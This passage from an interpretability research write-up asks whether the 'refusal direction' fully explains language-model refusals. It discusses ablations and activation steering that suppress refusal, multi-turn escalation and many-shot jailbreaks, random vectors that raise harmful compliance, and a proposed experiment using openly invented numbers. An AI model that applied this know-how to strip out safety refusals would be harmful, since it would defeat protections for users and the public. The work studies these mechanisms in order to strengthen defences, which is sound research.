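- Completeness: |F(C − K) − F(M − K)| is small for every subset K of the circuit, so the circuit and the model still match when both lose the same parts.
- Minimality: for every part v of the circuit, there is some K for which |F(C − K − v) − F(C − K)| is large, so no part is idle.

Completeness matters because models can have backup circuits. Suppose a model contains two circuits that can each do the task alone. A researcher who finds one of them has a faithful circuit. But if K is that entire circuit, removing K leaves nothing of the proposed mechanism, while the model still does the task with the other circuit. The gap between the two scores shows that the proposed mechanism is incomplete.

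Wang and colleagues found backups like this in GPT-2 small. When they knocked out all the heads that normally copy the right name to the output, the score fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. A simpler circuit without the backups matched the model's score more closely than the full circuit did (a gap of 0.1 compared with 0.46), but it was clearly incomplete. The full circuit stayed close to the model when they removed random subsets of heads, or whole groups of similar heads, from both. But a search for the worst subsets found gaps of up to 3.09, compared with the model's total score of 3.56.

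For refusal, the proposed mechanism is the refusal direction r, and the score can be the refusal rate on harmful requests. Because this mechanism has only one part, its only subsets are the empty set and r itself, so testing its completeness requires only a faithfulness test and an ablation. If r is the whole mechanism, ablating it should eliminate refusal, and any remaining refusal rate measures how incomplete r is.

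A faithfulness test would hold the rest of the activation at its average and let only the component along r vary from prompt to prompt. To pass, the model would have to keep refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Activation addition is a different test, because the researcher supplies the signal instead of letting the prompt produce it.

### Why completeness depends on the inputs

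F is an average over a chosen set of inputs, so all three criteria apply only to that set, and the model can behave differently on other inputs. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence that mentioned Mary a second time, GPT-2 small ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. They say they don't fully understand how the model processes these sentences, which their analysis didn't cover.

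*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports a similar dependence for circuits found automatically. One circuit for the same task had a faithfulness score of 0.07 on the two-person sentences used to find it and −0.62 on three-person sentences. This is a weak example because the circuit already scored poorly on the two-person sentences.

The knockout method also depends on the inputs, because replacing an output with its average removes only the information that varies across the reference sentences and keeps whatever they share.

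Single-prompt tests of refusal can miss part of the mechanism in a similar way. The requests in JailbreakBench have no assistant replies before them. If some part of the model weakens refusal after the assistant has complied several times, it would stay inactive on all of them, and neither adding nor ablating r would reveal it. Arditi and colleagues' claim that r is necessary and sufficient could therefore be true of single prompts but false of conversations, even if their experiments contain no mistakes.

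The same direction can also be nearly complete for one kind of refusal and incomplete for another. Joad and colleagues found that ablating a safety direction removed most of Gemma's safety refusals but left many of its other refusals.

### Detecting harm and carrying out a refusal

Calling r "the refusal mechanism" can mean that later layers turn a strong signal along r into a refusal. It can also mean that r includes the process by which the model recognises harm. These are separate claims about different stages:

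request → recognition of harm → signal along r → refusal

Addition and ablation both change the signal along the refusal direction r. They can test the effects of that signal, but not whether the model detected the harm.

A model can recognize harmful content and still not refuse. In the 13 cases that Xu and colleagues selected for their main test, Qwen answered the question-and-"Yes" version of a harmful claim without refusing. All 13 outputs kept the original claim and explicitly endorsed it, so the model had still interpreted the message correctly.

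O'Brien and colleagues built a system that deliberately separated the two stages. A classifier decided whether a single prompt was unsafe, and the system clamped Phi-3 Mini's refusal feature only if it was. This avoided much of the damage from constant steering and kept much of the safety benefit. They attribute the lost protection to unsafe prompts that the classifier missed. Steering still worked when it was on, but the missed prompts did not trigger it.

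An escalation could cause the same kind of failure inside a model if the later layers still respond to r but the conversation no longer produces the signal. A complete account of refusal in conversations must therefore also explain how the model detects harm.

### What addition and ablation can show

If adding the refusal direction r restores refusal after an escalation, the later layers still respond to r, but the attack may have worked without acting on r. If the model still refuses late in the conversation when r is ablated, it has another route to refusal. This second conclusion holds only if the same ablation stops the model from refusing when the request is sent alone, and if the model is responding to harm rather than repeating its earlier refusals.

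If ablation does stop late refusals, they probably require r, as single-prompt refusals do. But r need not be the whole mechanism. Suppose refusal requires both r and a second signal, s. Ablating r would end refusal even though s also matters. If s is always on in single prompts, adding r to a harmless prompt would cause refusal, and the single-prompt experiments would not reveal s. If several turns of compliance then switched s off, adding r would not cause refusal in a conversation.

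So addition can miss a backup route, and ablation can miss a second requirement. Researchers need both tests on the same kinds of conversation.

Xu and colleagues both restored and removed refusal, although only on single prompts. They removed it by copying activations from a question into the matching statement, at layer 52 and over the last 22 positions. This worked in all seven cases they used to choose the layer and in seven new ones. They copied whole activations, so these results locate the difference between the prompts at a layer and a set of positions, but don't reduce it to a single direction in activation space.

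### Five explanations of partial transfer

At least five explanations could account for an intervention that works on single prompts but only partly in conversations. Each predicts a different result:

| Explanation | Test that would single it out | Earlier cases that fit |
|---|---|---|
| The model does not detect the harm | Restoring refusal takes as large a dose as making the model refuse a matched harmless conversation | Crescendo answers that Bullwinkel and colleagues' probes labelled benign |
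| The direction has rotated | A direction refitted to late turns works at a smaller dose than r, but r works better on single prompts | Husieva and Alvarez's clearer separation with a direction fitted to attack conversations |
| The dose is too small | More of r restores refusal before harmless conversations are affected, and a refitted direction does no better | The jailbreaks in *AdaSteer*, which needed a larger dose the further they lay from refusal |
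| There are redundant routes | Refusal survives the ablation of either of two directions, but not of both together | Prakash and colleagues' inactive features, which switched on after others were removed |
| A later component overrides refusal | Adding r fails at every dose before a certain layer and works after it | Zhong and Li's late-layer restoration under a compliant persona |

Some earlier results have several possible explanations. Steering with O'Brien and colleagues' feature prevented about 90% of Phi-3 Mini's failures on single prompts but only 42% of Crescendo's successes. The dose may have been too small, the feature may have supplied only part of a normal refusal, or something later in the model may have overridden its effect. In the tool-channel ablations, tool refusals failed at lower doses than chat refusals, but this may show only that tool refusals start closer to the threshold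 at which refusal fails.

Redundant routes mainly explain why ablation fails. They could also explain why addition has only a weak effect late in a conversation, if the routes' effects sum and strengthening just one of them is not enough.

A rotated direction is easy to mistake for a small dose. If the direction that controls refusal has turned by an angle θ, adding an amount a along the old direction moves the activation by only

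a·cos θ

along the new one. At 60 degrees, doubling the dose fully makes up for the rotation. Restoring refusal with a larger dose therefore doesn't rule rotation out. The researcher also has to show that a refitted direction would not have needed less.

Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, give an example of rotation for a signal other than refusal. They trained probes to recognise single questions that lacked the information needed to answer them, then tested the probes on conversations in which the user revealed that information one piece at a time. In the middle and late layers of three of the four models, the probes' AUROC was between 0.20 and 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. Probes trained on conversations scored about 0.93.

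The direction found in conversations lay 57 to 81 degrees away from the whole set of single-question directions, so a push along even the best-aligned single-question direction would go only about 55% to 15% as far along the conversation direction. However, a simple classifier based on the user's words did as well as the conversation probes, so the new direction may partly reflect wording rather than the model's internal representation of missing information.

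For refusal itself, the gate in *ALTSTEER* is evidence against a large rotation after one harmless turn, though not after an escalation.

### Several directions that suppress refusal

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, provide some of the strongest evidence for redundancy on single prompts. They trained a vector to meet three goals, instead of computing it by subtracting averages. Adding the vector should make the model refuse harmless prompts, while ablating it should make the model answer harmful prompts and leave its answers to harmless ones unchanged.

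They then trained sets of orthogonal vectors b₁ to bₙ for which every positive combination should also control refusal:

r = λ₁b₁ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λᵢ ≥ 0

The directions that satisfy this form a cone. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. In the Qwen models, the least effective directions were much weaker in cones with more dimensions, especially in the smaller models.

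Finding a cone doesn't show that there are several mechanisms, because orthogonal directions can still affect each other. When the researchers ablated one direction, activations in later layers aligned less with another direction orthogonal to it. They therefore looked for representationally independent directions, where ablating either one doesn't change the activations' cosine similarity with the other at any layer.

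Several directions nearly met this standard and suppressed refusal better than random vectors did. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of these directions together kept raising attack success, and ablating four or more raised it above the result for the ordinary refusal direction. Ablating several ordinary directions from different layers did not produce this gain.

But these directions look more like separate contributions that the model adds together than like complete backups. Ablating the ordinary direction leaves the independent ones in place, yet it nearly eliminates refusal in many models. On a single prompt, what remains after ablation may be too weak to cause refusal. It's unclear whether it would also be too weak late in a conversation.

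It's also uncertain how much the model normally uses these directions, since optimisation can find vectors that break refusal but play no part in producing it. Wollschläger and colleagues tested this by training adversarial suffixes to suppress one of the independent directions. The suffixes suppressed it and jailbroke the model 36% of the time, but their training also rewarded an affirmative answer, so the suppression may not have caused the jailbreaks. The directions were trained on harmful answers from models with the ordinary refusal direction ablated, which may also have limited how different the new mechanisms could be.

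Ablating a separate direction at each layer can make a layer look redundant when it isn't. In Llama-3.1-8B, this method suppresses refusal even without ablation at the layer that provides the best single direction. The skipped layer may still matter, because ablation at the next layer can remove what it added.

### Different directions, shared circuits

Different directions can still have the same effect. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) compared refusal vectors from three methods. One used the standard difference in means, and the other two trained the vector on example answers. Applied at the same layer, the vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42.

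The researchers then traced which connections between later parts of the model carried the effect of each vector. For the usual refusal direction, about 10% of the connections recovered 85% of the effect in three models. The circuits for different vectors overlapped by about 90% or more in the two models where the researchers compared methods. A circuit found with one vector also worked well for the others, while random circuits twice the size recovered less than 10% of the effect.

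This supports the idea of a shared output stage, in which quite different signals lead to refusal through mostly the same connections. It also fits Wollschläger and colleagues' results if the independent directions they found feed into that stage separately.

Cheng and colleagues call their circuits complete because the connections outside them carried almost none of the steering effect. In Wang and colleagues' terms, this tests only the case where K is the whole circuit, so it could miss backups that a search through smaller subsets would reveal. Cheng and colleagues also traced only what changed when they added or subtracted a vector. Their circuits could therefore leave out a route that produces refusal without steering, as well as everything that happens before the steered layer, including the detection of harm.

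They also steered each model while holding its attention patterns at their unsteered values, and this reduced steering's effect by only 8.83% on average. Holding fixed the information that the attention heads carried reduced it by 64%. Refusal steering therefore seems to change what the model takes from earlier tokens much more than which tokens it attends to. If this is also true after an escalation, adding r won't stop the model from attending to its earlier compliant replies. The tests covered only single prompts, with one steering layer per model.

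### Unrelated vectors that break refusal

A successful ablation is weaker evidence if almost any disturbance would have had the same effect. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, added random vectors to models from the Llama, Qwen and Falcon families. Harmful compliance rose from 0% to between 2% and 27%, depending on the model and prompt. The later conference version gives 1% to 13%.

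In the first version's larger test, the researchers tried 1,000 random vectors on 100 JailbreakBench requests. Llama-3 8B complied 17% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B 10%. The vectors were very large, at 2 and 1.5 times the average length of the models' activations. Increasing the strength did not always increase compliance, because the answers eventually became incoherent and the judge counted those as safe.

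Steering vectors built for harmless purposes can also weaken refusal. *Steering Externalities* (2026) found that steering a model to be more compliant or to write in JSON made jailbreaks substantially more successful.

Some of this damage may still involve the refusal direction r. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that the effect on safety of steering vectors built for other purposes was correlated with their overlap with r. Removing the overlapping component consistently reduced the effect, which supports the idea that r is a bottleneck.

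Random vectors are harder to explain in this way. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the cosine similarity between a random vector and r is typically about 1/√4096, or 0.016, in magnitude. A random vector twice as long as the average activation would change the component along r by only about 3% of the activation's length. Later layers might still turn the disturbance into a larger drop along r. Measuring the refusal signal after those layers would test this.

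Random directions therefore make a useful control for addition, but a poor one for ordinary ablation. An activation usually has very little component along a random direction, so removing that component changes almost nothing. A fairer control would move the activation as far as ablating r does, but along a random unit vector u:

h′ = h − (r̂·h)u

If refusal disappears under ablation but survives this control, the size of the disturbance can't be the explanation.

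### An experiment to separate the explanations

An experiment could separate the five explanations by testing three directions in four kinds of context. The directions would be the single-prompt refusal direction, one fitted to late turns, and a random one, all scaled to the same length. The contexts would be single prompts, escalations, many-shot prompts, and harmless long contexts matched to the attacks in length and topic.

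The usual method for computing r has to change to produce a multi-turn direction. On single prompts, the model refuses the harmful requests, so subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one captures refusal. After a successful escalation, the model complies with the harmful request, and the same subtraction would mostly capture harm or topic. The multi-turn direction should come from comparing conversations where the model still refuses at a late turn with matched harmless ones. Researchers should fit it on one set of attacks and test it on others, because directions from different attacks can differ greatly.

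In the addition tests, the researchers would replay each conversation at a range of doses and record refusals, harmful answers and broken text separately. They would mainly measure the dose at which the model refuses half the time. For harmful single prompts, which the model already refuses, this dose would be negative.

With 200 conversations in each context, the 95% margin of error on a refusal rate near 50% is about 7 points. Testing three directions at six doses in four contexts would require 14,400 answers at one layer, which is feasible for a small open model.

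The half-refusal dose can separate changes in harm detection from rotation of the refusal direction. Suppose the model refuses whenever its activation passes a threshold along one direction. Adding a poorly aligned vector would then raise the required dose by the same factor for attacks and matched harmless conversations, so the ratio between those two doses shows how much of the harm signal survives. Comparing the doses for the two fitted directions shows which is better aligned with refusal in that context.

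If an attack only weakens the refusal signal, the curve of refusal rate against steering dose should shift towards larger doses but still approach 100%. If refusal levels off at 40%, something prevents steering from working in the other 60% of conversations. Repeating the test at later layers would show whether a component between the original layer and the later ones overrides the signal.

The ablation tests would use conversations in which the model still refuses. The researchers would remove the single-prompt and multi-turn directions, first separately and then together, and run the size-matched random control. They would repeat the single-prompt ablation on the same final requests without the preceding conversation.

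### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A dose of 1 means adding a vector as long as r, and the table shows the dose at which the model refuses half the time:

| Context | Single-prompt direction | Multi-turn direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful single prompts | −0.8 | −1.6 | Not reached |
| Escalations | 1.2 | 0.6 | Not reached |
| Harmless conversations matched to the escalations | 2.0 | 1.0 | Not reached |
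| Many-shot prompts | 0.4 | 0.8 | Not reached |
| Harmless long prompts matched to the many-shot prompts | 1.0 | 2.0 | Not reached |

A researcher who added 0.5 times the single-prompt direction would stop most many-shot attacks but few escalations, and might report partial transfer. The reason is in the full table.

With either fitted direction, an escalation needs 60% of the dose that a matched harmless conversation needs. The model therefore still distinguishes harmful conversations from harmless ones, which rules out a complete failure to detect harm as the explanation. But in both kinds of conversation, the multi-turn direction needs half the dose that the single-prompt direction needs, while on single prompts it needs twice the dose, which is the pattern expected from rotation.

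The many-shot prompts show no such rotation, because the single-prompt direction works better there. Adding only 0.3 of it would have been too little to stop most of these attacks.

Increasing the single-prompt direction to 1.5 would stop most escalations, and the model would still answer in most of the matched harmless conversations, but it would refuse most of the harmless long prompts. Adding 0.7 of the multi-turn direction would stop most escalations while still letting the model answer most harmless conversations and long prompts, though many of the many-shot attacks would still succeed.

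Now suppose the researcher has 200 conversations in which the model still refuses at turn eight:

| Ablation | Requests still refused |
|---|---|
| Single-prompt direction | 62% |
| Multi-turn direction | 6% |
| Both directions | 4% |
| Size-matched random control | 94% |
| Single-prompt direction, same requests sent alone | 3% |

The single-prompt direction is nearly complete for these requests when they are sent alone, but clearly incomplete after an escalation. Removing only the multi-turn direction ends almost all the late refusals, which again suggests rotation. Redundant routes would have been the better explanation if removing either direction alone had left about 60% of refusals and removing both had left 4%.
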